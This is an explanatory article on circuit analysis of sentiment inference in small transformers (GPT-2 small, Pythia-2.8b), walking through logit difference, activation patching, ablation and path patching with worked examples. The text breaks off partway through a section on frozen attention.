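# Circuit analysis of mood inference in small transformers

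## The tasks, the models and the parts of a transformer

Circuit analysis looks for the few internal parts of a trained neural network that produce one narrow behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network has learned, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable code. Mood inference is a behaviour simple enough to study this way. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied it with very short, unfinished stories. One reads, "Carl hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible. Jack loves parties ...". Most readers would sooner continue with "excited" than "nervous", and so does the language model Pythia-2.8b.

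For that to happen, the model has to connect the last word with Jack's attitude. A language model predicts the next word from a list of numbers it has built up at the last word so far. In this story that word is "very", which has no bearing on parties, and the useful word, "loves", is eighteen words earlier. Counting pleasant and unpleasant words over the whole story would not help, because Carl's dislike cancels Jack's enthusiasm. The model has to link "loves" to Jack rather than to Carl, carry that information forward to "very", and use it there to score "excited" higher than "nervous".

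### From tokens to scores

Both models in this work are transformers, a type of network that first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The revised version of *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) shows a story about John and Anne cut into 36 tokens, including a marker that opens the text. Each comma and full stop is a separate token, and "Gala" is split into two.

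The model starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. The stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later one cancels it. In small models the vector may have hundreds of dimensions, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128, so different heads can use different parts of the stream without interfering with each other.

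Each layer has an attention stage followed by an MLP stage. The attention stage consists of several heads that run side by side, and a head moves information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at token $j$. A head has four matrices of learned weights, and with three of them it computes a query, a key and a value at each token:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

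It then compares the query at the receiving token $i$ with the key at every token $j$ up to and including $i$. A softmax (a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1) gives the attention pattern $A_{ij}$, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, gives the head's output:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\,(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

These formulas leave out some rescaling that real models apply. If a head at "very" puts a weight of 0.7 on "loves" and 0.3 on the opening marker, it adds to the stream at "very" 0.7 times whatever $W_O W_V$ extracts from "loves", plus 0.3 times whatever it extracts from the marker. Elhage and colleagues point out that the pattern $A$ determines which tokens the information comes from, while $W_O W_V$ determines what the head takes from them and in what form it arrives. A head could attend almost entirely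 to "loves" and carry over only the fact that it is a verb, so a picture of where a head attends is, on its own, weak evidence about what the head does.

One head could not solve the Jack story alone. The token "loves" starts out as the same vector whoever is doing the loving, and "very" starts out with no trace of whose mood is in question. Some earlier head has to bring a name and an attitude together in one stream before a later head can deliver the right attitude to the end. Layers run in order, so a head can use only what lower layers have written, and two heads in the same layer cannot feed each other. The usual label for a head records its place in this order. "8.5" means head 5 in layer 8, with both counts starting from zero. (Some diagrams use L8H5 for the same head.)

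The MLP (multilayer perceptron) stage works on the stream one token at a time. It can transform the information already at a token but cannot fetch any from another, so a study of how Jack's attitude travels concentrates on the heads. A less principled reason for this focus is that MLPs have been harder to understand. Elhage and colleagues report much less success with them, and most of their paper deals with toy transformers that have none. Tigges and colleagues also looked almost only at heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. The model still did well when they knocked out any single MLP except the one in the first layer, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer. An account of the heads alone can therefore be right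 about how information moves between tokens and still miss much of the computation.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's vector into logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Two fill-in-the-blank tasks

Tigges and colleagues built two sets of prompts from templates. The easier one is the movie-review task, with prompts of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb always agree in sentiment, so a prompt has "incredible" with "enjoyed" or "horrible" with "hated", never a mixture. The researchers wanted the simplest task that would draw out sentiment from the smallest models by plain next-word prediction, without any further training. The word lists, from the appendix to the 2023 version, contain 85 adjectives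 and 8 verbs:

| Words | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives for training | 31, among them "perfect", "cheerful", "adequate" | 24, among them "dreadful", "dull", "inferior" |
| Adjectives for testing | 16, among them "stunning", "modern", "crisp" | 14, among them "vile", "noisy", "ancient" |
| Verbs | enjoyed, loved, liked, appreciated, admired | hated, disliked, despised |
| Answer tokens | great, amazing, awesome, good, perfect | terrible, awful, bad, horrible, disgusting |

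"Training" in the table means fitting the sentiment direction, a line in the residual stream along which positive and negative text separate. This fitting does not change the language models. According to the main text, one such fit used 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, but the lists contain 31 and 24. Some test words are also doubtful, since a film can be "ancient" or "modern" without being bad or good.

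The overlap between the lists matters more. All ten answer tokens also appear among the training adjectives. If the prompt describes the film as "perfect", a model can raise the score of a correct answer just by repeating that adjective. Averaging over five answers on each side reduces this effect, since repetition raises the score of only one of the five, but the task still does not cleanly separate judging sentiment from repeating a word.

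The template for the mood-story task has two characters, each described in one sentence with two verbs. The first verb is "loves" or "hates" and the second is "joins" or "avoids". The two verbs always agree, so the story states each character's attitude twice. The characters always hold opposite attitudes. Their names come from a list of thirteen (Carl, Jack, Anne, Mary and so on), and the last sentence repeats the first character's name in half of the stories and the second character's in the other half. Only "excited" and "nervous" count as answers.

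These rules prevent a model from doing well by using obvious shortcuts. Every story contains one character who loves parties and one who hates them, so the overall balance of sentiment words carries no information about the answer. A model that always relied on the most recent attitude, or always on the first, would be right half the time. To do better, it has to use the name. The rules also make the texts very uniform, since only the names and four verbs vary. Tigges and colleagues used only the first 16 items where computing power was limited.

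### Logit difference

To score an answer, Tigges and colleagues use the logit difference, which is the model's score for the positive answers minus its score for the negative ones. Wang and colleagues had used it to compare two names, the right one and the wrong one. The sentiment work extends it to sets of answers. With $n$ positive tokens and $n$ negative ones, the logit difference for a prompt $x$ is

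$$\mathrm{LD}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, \mathrm{logit}(t_i^{\mathrm{pos}}) - \mathrm{logit}(t_i^{\mathrm{neg}}) \,\right]$$

For the movie reviews $n$ is 5, and for the mood stories it is 1. A value above zero means the model leans towards the positive answers, so the value should be negative for a story about someone who hates parties.

Softmax exponentiates logits, so a token whose logit is $d$ higher than another's is $e^d$ times as probable. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 on the two-name task of Wang and colleagues. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

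Tigges and colleagues prefer this measure to plain accuracy because it picks up small effects. If disabling a head shrinks the lead of "excited" over "nervous" from 3 to 2, the logit difference changes but the model's answer, and therefore its accuracy, does not. Most single heads have effects about that size or smaller. But the measure excludes every token outside the two lists. A model might score "tired" highest as the next word after "Jack feels very" and still get a large logit difference, as long as "excited" scored well above "nervous".

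### Two models, both small

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI described in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each, for a total of 144, numbered by layer and head from 0.0 to 11.11. It can do the movie-review task. Many interpretability studies have used it, so its heads are about as well known as those of any language model.

Tigges and colleagues chose the smallest model that could do each task. The mood stories required a larger one, Pythia-2.8b, which has 2.8 billion parameters (learned weights) and belongs to Pythia, a family of models built for research on how language models change with training and size. "Small" therefore covers both a model at the bottom of the range that can finish a one-line review and a much larger one that can track two people's attitudes separately. Both are small compared with GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

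The researchers describe Pythia-2.8b as the smallest model that could perform the task, which makes sense if they mean the smallest in the GPT-2 and Pythia families, from which they first drew their models. The 2024 version repeats this description but also reports a mood-story experiment on Qwen-1.8b and Gemma-2b, which are smaller going by their names. The description does not establish 2.8 billion parameters as a general threshold for following two characters through a story.

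### What counts as a circuit

Wang and colleagues treat the whole model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Tigges and colleagues use a more cautious version of this definition, in which the subgraph need only account for a significant proportion of the behaviour on a task chosen in advance.

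The phrase "a significant proportion" in that definition sets no fixed threshold, so two teams could draw a circuit's boundary in different places and both satisfy it. A circuit is also specific to its task. A set of heads that explains how GPT-2 small completes one movie-review template may not explain how it handles sarcasm or a restaurant review. To decide which heads belong, researchers replace or remove one component's output and measure how much the logit difference changes. They can do this because each head's contribution is a separate term in the sum that makes up the residual stream.

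Interest in how networks represent sentiment predates circuit analysis. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which were favourable. When they fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal state, they found that a single unit tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at 1, the network generated favourable reviews. Holding it at −1 produced unfavourable ones, though these sometimes contained a happy sentence.

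That result shows that a network can pick up sentiment just by learning to predict text. It does not show how sentiment gets from one word to another. That question hardly arises in a recurrent network, where a single state carries everything the network retains from one byte to the next. A transformer keeps a separate stream for each token, so researchers can look for how sentiment moves between streams.

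The tools for finding circuits came from work on vision. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, in *Zoom In*, proposed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. The nodes of their circuits were features, which are smaller units than whole attention heads. Elhage and colleagues extended this work to transformers in 2021, starting with toy models of at most two layers, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues followed Wang's procedure to study sentiment in 2023. By the 2024 version of their paper, they had moved the circuits to an appendix, and the main text focused on the sentiment direction and on how the models store sentiment at commas and full stops.

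## Activation patching and ablation

Where a head attends is only weak evidence of what it does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the experiments that led researchers to distrust attention patterns. Jain and Wallace altered the patterns drastically and got identical predictions. Michel and colleagues found that they could remove some heads with high average attention with hardly any loss in performance, while some less conspicuous heads were critical. To learn whether a head matters, researchers have to change what it does and look at the output.

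Activation patching replaces an activation with the value that the same component produced on a different prompt. An activation is any value the network computes during a run, such as one head's output at one token.

### One patch, step by step

The original prompt is "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The flipped prompt replaces "incredible" with "horrible" and "enjoyed" with "hated". GPT-2 small splits the text into 19 tokens, including the opening marker at position 0. The adjective is at position 6, the verb at 9, the second "movie" at 17 and the final "is" at 18. The logit differences in these steps are invented.

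1. Run the original prompt and store every activation. The logit difference is +3.
2. Run the flipped prompt without interfering. The logit difference is −3.
3. Run the flipped prompt again, but overwrite one activation. For example, when head 7.1 produces its output at the second "movie", replace that output with the one stored from the original prompt.
4. Let the rest of the run proceed and read the new logit difference.

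Suppose the result is −2.4. Patching one head's output at one token has closed 0.6 of the 6-point gap between the prompts, so that output carries some of the difference in sentiment. Activations below layer 7 still come from the prompt with "horrible" and "hated". Above that point, the model recomputes whatever depends on the patched value. Heads attend only to the current and earlier positions, so the change can affect only the second "movie" and "is".

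The researchers then repeat steps 3 and 4 for another component or position. Covering all 144 heads at all 19 positions takes 2,736 runs for a single pair of prompts. A coarser sweep that treats each layer's attention stage as one unit takes 228 runs. Tigges and colleagues ran coarse sweeps over the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, and found that the attention output mattered only at the second "movie".

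Some results in a sweep are trivial. Replacing the stream at position 6 before the first layer is the same as typing "incredible" instead of "horrible". Replacing the stream at "is" after the last layer gives +3 whatever happened inside the model. The informative results come from the layers in between, where the important position changes from one layer to the next. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with the residual stream, then moving to finer components, and ending with path patching, which sends the replaced value to only one chosen receiver. In large models, gradient-based approximations can reduce the computation a sweep needs.

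### Why the prompts must match

Each stored activation belongs to a token position. If the flipped adjective took two tokens instead of one, every later token would move one place along, and position 17 would hold "This" rather than "movie". The patch would then put an activation computed at one word into the stream at another, and this mismatch could change the output. Tigges and colleagues had the same problem with natural text from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film review sentences with human sentiment labels. They paired phrases with equal numbers of tokens, which gave 460 pairs. Equal length made the sentiment words more likely to fall at similar positions but did not guarantee it.

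The prompts should also match in everything except the property under study, because patching can only reveal components whose output differs between the two. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that process language. In the movie-review pair, a head that detects that the next word should be an adjective has the same output on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model would perform badly without it.

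The adjective and the verb both change between the two prompts, so the experiment cannot distinguish a head that relies on "incredible" from one that relies on "enjoyed". Changing only one of the words would produce a mixed review, which the task excludes.

### Two ways to report an effect

So far the original values went into the flipped run. Researchers also do the reverse, putting flipped values into the original run to see how far the logit difference falls. They report the fall in two ways, and the same result can look twice as large in one as in the other. Call them the share of the gap, $G$, and the percentage change, $P$:

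$$G = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{orig}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{patched}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{orig}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{flipped}}}, \qquad P = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{orig}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

The share of the gap compares the fall with the whole distance between the two prompts. The percentage change compares it with the original logit difference alone. All the numbers in this table are invented:

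| Original LD | Flipped LD | Patched LD | Share of the gap | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −3 | +3 | 0% | 0% |
| +3 | −3 | +1.5 | 25% | −50% |
| +3 | −3 | 0 | 50% | −100% |
| +3 | −3 | −3 | 100% | −200% |
| +4 | −1 | −1 | 100% | −125% |
| +1 | −4 | −4 | 100% | −500% |

A full reversal is always 100% of the gap. As a percentage change it is −200% only if the prompts are symmetric, meaning that their logit differences are equal in size and opposite in sign. The general conversion is

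$$P = -G\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{flipped}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{orig}}}\right)$$

which becomes $P = -2G$ for symmetric prompts. When original values go into the flipped run, the natural figure is the share of the gap that the patch restores, which is $1 - G$. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, report logit differences in this form, with 0 for the untouched corrupted run and 1 for full recovery. The patch of head 7.1 in the invented example restores 10%.

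The glossary in the 2024 version of Tigges and colleagues' paper describes both measures. It scales the "logit difference metric" so that 1 means the logit difference has changed sign but kept its size, which for symmetric prompts is the share of the gap. It also gives the percentage change as the default patching metric. The results suggest that they used both. When they patched their whole movie-review circuit at the adjective and the verb, the logit difference dropped by 75% and 97% of the predictions flipped. If the 75% were a percentage change, the average would still favour the original answer, so the 3% of cases that did not flip would have to outweigh the 97% that did. If it were a share of the gap between +3 and −3, the logit difference would fall from +3 to −1.5, which is consistent with most predictions flipping.

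One mood-story experiment produced a change of −181% in Qwen-1.8b. If that figure is a share of the gap between the original and flipped prompts, the patch pushed the model far past its answer to the flipped prompt. If it is a percentage change, the patch fell a little short of full reversal (−200%), which is much more plausible. The corresponding figure for Pythia-2.8b is −75%. If that is also a percentage change and the prompts are symmetric, the patch covered only 37.5% of the gap, and the model on average still preferred the original answer.

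### What the measures hide

Tigges and colleagues also report the logit-flip rate, the percentage of cases in which the logit difference changes sign. It shows whether an effect is large enough to change the answer, but small changes in the logit difference near zero can shift the rate a lot. Suppose every prompt has a logit difference of +3 and its flipped partner has −3. A patch that lowers every case to +0.1 covers 48% of the gap and has a flip rate of 0%, while one that lowers every case to −0.1 covers 52% and has a flip rate of 100%.

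An average logit difference does not show how the effect varies across prompts. An average shift of 50% of the gap could mean that every prompt moved halfway, or that half of them reversed completely and the rest did not move. The flip rate would help to distinguish these cases. The share of the gap also omits the gap's size, so half of a 6-point gap and half of a 0.6-point gap are both reported as 50%. The percentage change does not account for the model's score on the flipped prompt, and it becomes very large if the original logit difference is close to zero.

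Heimersheim and Nanda point out another problem. A logit difference can rise because the right answer's score rose or because the wrong answer's score fell. In a flipped run the model strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that scrambles the computation and makes all the scores similar can look like a partial recovery. With the invented numbers, moving from −3 to 0 restores half the gap even if no positive sentiment has reached the end of the prompt. They recommend also checking each answer's score.

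### Sufficient or necessary

Putting original values into a flipped run tests whether they are enough to restore the original behaviour. Putting flipped values into an original run tests whether the original behaviour depended on the values they replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Their example of three components joined by a logical gate is easy to adapt to reviews. Suppose head A carries the adjective's sentiment to the end, head B carries the verb's, and a later component C uses both to favour "great" over "terrible".

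If C favours "great" only when A and B both deliver praise, the three form an AND gate. Restoring A in the flipped run achieves nothing, because B still delivers "hated". Restoring B alone fails for the same reason, and only restoring C works. In the original run, spoiling any one of the three breaks the behaviour. If praise from either head is enough for C, the three form an OR gate and the results swap over:

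| Structure | Single patches that restore the behaviour | Single patches that break it |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both A and B | C | A, B, C |
| OR: C needs either A or B | A, B, C | C |

A researcher who patched in only one direction could miss two of the three components. Real transformers can contain both AND and OR structures. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda describe a later head that depends on an earlier one as an AND, and redundant heads working in parallel as an OR. Sometimes redundancy appears only after an intervention, when later heads partly compensate for the one that researchers disabled.

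Restoring C works because its stored value comes from a run in which everything below C was intact, so the value already includes the contributions of A and B. A successful restoration therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a place through which the necessary information passes, rather than the whole circuit.

For sentiment, the two directions are harder to keep apart because the flipped prompt is also a valid review. If C needs praise from both heads to favour "great", then criticism from either head is enough to make it favour "terrible", so C acts as an AND gate for praise and an OR gate for criticism. Putting A's positive value into the negative review can then be described equally well as failing to restore praise or failing to break criticism. Averaging over positive and negative originals would mix the two directions.

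The direction of patching is also not always clear in the sentiment work. The methods section of the 2024 version describes patching original activations into the flipped run, but the glossary describes the reverse. The circuit analysis refers to "damage" to the logit difference, which suggests that the patches disrupted the model's behavior rather than restored it. The percentage given for a head measures how far the patch moved the output, but whether it is evidence that the head is necessary or sufficient depends on the direction used in that experiment.

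### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution without needing a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Kadem and Zheng recount that Michel and colleagues did this to each of the 144 heads in the language model BERT, one at a time, and found that most contributed little. But zeroing a head can disrupt later layers even if the head carries no information about the task. The head may add roughly the same vector to the stream on every prompt, and the later layers were trained with that vector present.

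Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset, which keeps the constant part and removes what varies from prompt to prompt. Tigges and colleagues applied it to commas in the Treebank, replacing the residual stream at each one with the average comma vector for that layer. The result depends on the dataset, since an average over equally many positive and negative reviews should be roughly neutral, but one over mostly favourable reviews would be somewhat positive. An average of many vectors may also be a vector the model never produces, so Kadem and Zheng consider mean ablation only a partial answer to the problem of unusual activations.

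Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output from a run on another prompt, so the replacement is a value the model actually produces. If that prompt is the flipped partner, this is the same as patching a flipped value into the original run. With a randomly chosen prompt, the replacement will sometimes carry the same sentiment as the original, which dilutes the effect.

Percentages from ablation and patching are not directly comparable. If a neutral average removes all sentiment information, a logit difference of +3 should fall to about 0, a change of −100%. Patching in the opposite sentiment can bring it to −3, a change of −200%. An ablation that changes the logit difference by −50% may therefore remove as much relevant information as a patch that changes it by −100%.

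Redundant heads are a problem for every kind of ablation. Kadem and Zheng describe two heads that do the same job. Removing either one has little effect, so each looks unimportant when tested alone, but removing both has a large effect. They conclude that a head's importance depends on which other components are present.

### Direct logit attribution

Another method needs no intervention. Since the residual stream is a sum and the logits are close to a linear function of it, the logit difference splits into one term per component:

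$$\mathrm{LD}(x) \approx \sum_c u \cdot h_c(x)_{\mathrm{last}}$$

Here $h_c(x)_{\mathrm{last}}$ is what component $c$ adds at the last token, and $u$ is the average output vector for the positive answers minus the average for the negative ones. For the mood stories, $u$ is the output vector for "excited" minus the one for "nervous". The formula leaves out a final rescaling, which researchers usually hold fixed. A head with a term of +0.4 directly raises the logit difference by 0.4. This technique, called direct logit attribution, gives the terms for all the heads from one ordinary run.

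Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds at the last token. The sum omits whatever head 7.1 writes at the second "movie", even if a later head copies it to "is". A head can also get a large term for reasons unrelated to the review. If it always favours "great" over "terrible" because "great" is more common, its term is positive on both prompts. Patching that head would show no effect, since its output is the same in both runs.

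The same additive structure is the main reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other metrics. A component can add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but its effect on a probability depends on the probability's starting value. Adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty.

### How much the method changes the result

Zhang and Nanda tested whether such choices affect what researchers find by comparing two ways of making the corrupted prompt. Symmetric token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones of equal length, as in the movie-review pairs. Gaussian noising keeps the prompt and adds large random numbers to the key words' starting vectors.

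On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", earlier work with noise had located much of the processing in the early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL with noise, but it almost disappeared with word replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the effects were more concentrated with word replacement.

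Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and the two-name task of Wang and colleagues gives some evidence for this. On 500 normal prompts, the heads that copy the right name to the output gave that name an average attention weight of 0.58. After word replacement, the pattern was the same with the names exchanged. After noising, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention recovered the logit difference fully after word replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noising (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend word replacement wherever the prompts allow it.

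The results also depended on which words were replaced. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name left most of the three main name-copying heads undetected, but almost every technique detected all three when the earlier mentions of both names were corrupted instead. So failing to detect a head in one sweep is not good evidence that the model doesn't use it.

The choice of metric also affected which heads were detected. Two heads in the two-name circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the right answer. With word replacement, the logit difference detected both, but probability missed 11.10. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of 0.027. Restoring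 head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability dropped to 0.0005, too low for this metric to detect either harmful head. The logit difference still detected both because it can fall below zero.

They tested only one direction, putting clean values into corrupted runs, and only models of up to 6 billion parameters. The movie-review task stays within that size limit, and the sentiment pairs follow the advice on word replacement. This agreement isn't independent support, though, because Nanda is an author of both papers.

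Heimersheim and Nanda add that the best metric depends on the purpose. Accuracy is a poor guide when searching for a circuit, because a single component that happens to change the answer can get all the credit. It is more suitable for checking a finished circuit, to see whether the model still gets the answer right. They recommend prompts with narrow differences for the search and a wide range of prompts for the check. They also suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model.

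More recent work still uses the basic method, with variations. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) follows it closely, patching clean values into a corrupted run and measuring the change in logit difference. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) instead sums the probabilities of words that fit each reading of an idiom, and treats a drop after patching as a sign that the component is necessary. Unlike logit differences, probabilities cannot fall below zero, so a reading that starts out improbable has little room to drop.

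*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, describes the same three runs. It treats a shift towards the source prompt's answer as evidence of sufficiency, and the absence of a shift as evidence that the relevant information lies elsewhere. The second inference is too strong because, in the AND example, head A carries information that the model needs, yet restoring A alone doesn't change the output.

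## Path patching and automated circuit search

Activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which later components use what it writes. When a researcher replaces a head's output, every downstream component receives the new value, so the change in the logit difference combines the effects through all of them.

An invented model with three heads shows the problem. Let $s$ be the sentiment of a movie review, +1 in the original prompt and −1 in the flipped one. Head A copies it to the second "movie", so $a = s$. Heads B and C sit in later layers and each write a number at the final "is", and the logit difference is the sum of their two numbers. The heads could be connected in either of these ways:

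- Wiring 1: B writes $2a$ and C writes $s + a$, taking $s$ straight from the adjective.
- Wiring 2: B writes $s + a$ and C writes $2a$.

Both versions give a logit difference of +4 on the original prompt and −4 on the flipped one. In both, putting A's output from the flipped prompt into the original run lowers the logit difference by 6, and doing the same with B or C lowers it by 4. Activation patching therefore gives the same three numbers for two different circuits.

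### Sender, receiver and frozen heads

Path patching can tell the wirings apart. Wang and colleagues introduced it for their two-name task. It changes what one component (the sender) delivers to another (the receiver) and leaves the sender's other routes alone:

1. Run the original and flipped prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's flipped output in place, and freeze every other head at its original output. Store the input that now arrives at the receiver.
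3. Run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen, but give the receiver the input from step 2. Let everything after the receiver recompute.
4. Compare the logit difference with its original value.

Take wiring 1 with A as sender and B as receiver. In step 2 the value −1 arrives at B. In step 3 B writes −2, while C still receives the original +1 from A and writes 2. The logit difference falls from 4 to 0. If C is the receiver instead, B stays at 2 and C writes 1 − 1 = 0, so the logit difference falls only to 2. In wiring 2 the results swap:

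| Patch | Fall in wiring 1 | Fall in wiring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, all routes | 6 | 6 |
| B, all routes | 4 | 4 |
| C, all routes | 4 | 4 |
| A to B only | 4 | 2 |
| A to C only | 2 | 4 |

In this model C does not read B's output. If it did, the change to A would reach C both directly and through B, and freezing B in step 2 would keep only the direct route. Wang and colleagues froze the heads but not the MLPs, so a path they call "direct" may pass through MLPs but not through any other head. The effects of A's two paths add up to its total effect of 6 only because the example is linear, and in a real transformer they might not add up to the total.

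The receiver can also be the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The patch then measures a head's direct effect on the answer. This effect is zero for A, since A writes at "movie" and the model predicts the answer at "is". Unlike direct logit attribution, path patching assigns no effect to a head that favours "great" equally for every review.

A sender can affect a later head through that head's query, key or value, and a researcher can patch just one of these inputs instead of treating the whole head as the receiver. Wang and colleagues did this with the queries of the heads that copy the right name, and found earlier heads that influence where those heads attend.

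### Testing a set of paths at once

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any number of paths. They explain it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Giving each appearance its own label makes the paths separately adjustable:

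$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

We can test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output by setting $x_3$ to the flipped prompt, keeping the other three at the original prompt, and seeing whether the output changes. Patching all of $f_0$ would not test this claim, because it would also alter $x_1$.

A hypothesis in this scheme is a list of the paths that matter. Researchers feed a different input down all the other paths and measure how far the output moves. The score is

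$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the unlisted paths are patched}}{\text{average change when all paths are patched}}$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" completes a later "N" with "athan". They used a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and measured the change in its prediction loss against a baseline that patched all paths through its two induction heads. The standard account of induction, in which one head records the preceding token and another looks up that record, explained 28.2% of the behaviour. Adding paths on which first-layer heads attend to the current token raised this to 48.6%. The expanded account still left about half of the heads' effect unexplained. Knowing only that both heads matter would not have revealed this gap. However, the score only measures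 how well the chosen paths account for the behaviour, so a list of paths can score perfectly without anyone knowing what the components on them compute.

Testing every possible path is impractical even in a small model. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP stages, and a path can go through or skip each one, which gives $2^{24}$ paths, nearly 17 million, before counting separate heads and tokens.

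### Working backwards from the answer

Tigges and colleagues took over the search procedure of Wang and colleagues, which starts at the output and follows only the strongest connections:

1. Path-patch each head with the final residual stream as receiver, and rank the heads by how much the logit difference changes.
2. Look at where the top heads attend, and form a rough idea of what they do.
3. Make these heads, or a distinct group of them, the receivers, and path-patch the earlier heads into them.
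4. Repeat with the heads this turns up, until the trail reaches the words that carry the sentiment.

The number of possible sender heads falls as path patching traces a circuit back to earlier layers. In GPT-2 small, the only heads that can send information to a head in layer 8 are the 96 in layers 0 to 7.

In the first round on the movie reviews, the researchers kept the four heads whose patches reduced the logit difference by at least 5%. Two of these heads attended to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, so the researchers made those two the receivers and looked for the earlier heads that had put sentiment there.

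Researchers chose the receivers by reading attention patterns, and the threshold was also a judgement. One of the two heads from the second round shifted the logit difference by 4%, less than the 5% required at the start. Repeating the analysis with lower thresholds then added three weaker heads. The number of heads in the final circuit therefore depends partly on when the researchers decide to stop. The procedure can also miss a whole branch, because a head that falls below the threshold in one round never becomes a receiver, so the search doesn't find the heads that feed it. This is a particular risk with redundant heads.

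### Value-weighted attention

Step 2 of the search relies on attention patterns, which are poor evidence by themselves, partly because softmax weights always sum to 1. A head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something, and may give most of its weight to a token from which it copies almost nothing.

Value-weighted attention corrects for this. It multiplies each attention weight by the length (norm) of the value vector at that token:

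$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert$$

Suppose a head at "very" puts a weight of 0.8 on the opening marker and 0.2 on "loves", and the value vectors there have lengths 0.1 and 4. The marker has the larger raw weight, but multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector gives 0.08 for the marker and 0.8 for "loves". Tigges and colleagues, who credit the idea to Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), prefer this measure because it identifies the positions from which a head moves a significant amount of information.

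A long vector may have nothing to do with sentiment, though, and the head's output matrix can still shrink or discard part of it. To learn what a head copies, a researcher has to look at its output. Wang and colleagues tested the heads they suspected of copying names by taking the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, passing it through the head's value and output matrices, and converting the result to logits. For the three suspected heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

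### Frozen attention

A head can respond to a change in its input by moving different information or by attending to different tokens, and an ordinary patch may cause both. Write $A$ and $v$ for the attention weights and values before a patch, and $A'$ and $v'$ for those after it. Leaving out the output matrix, the change in what the head delivers splits in two:

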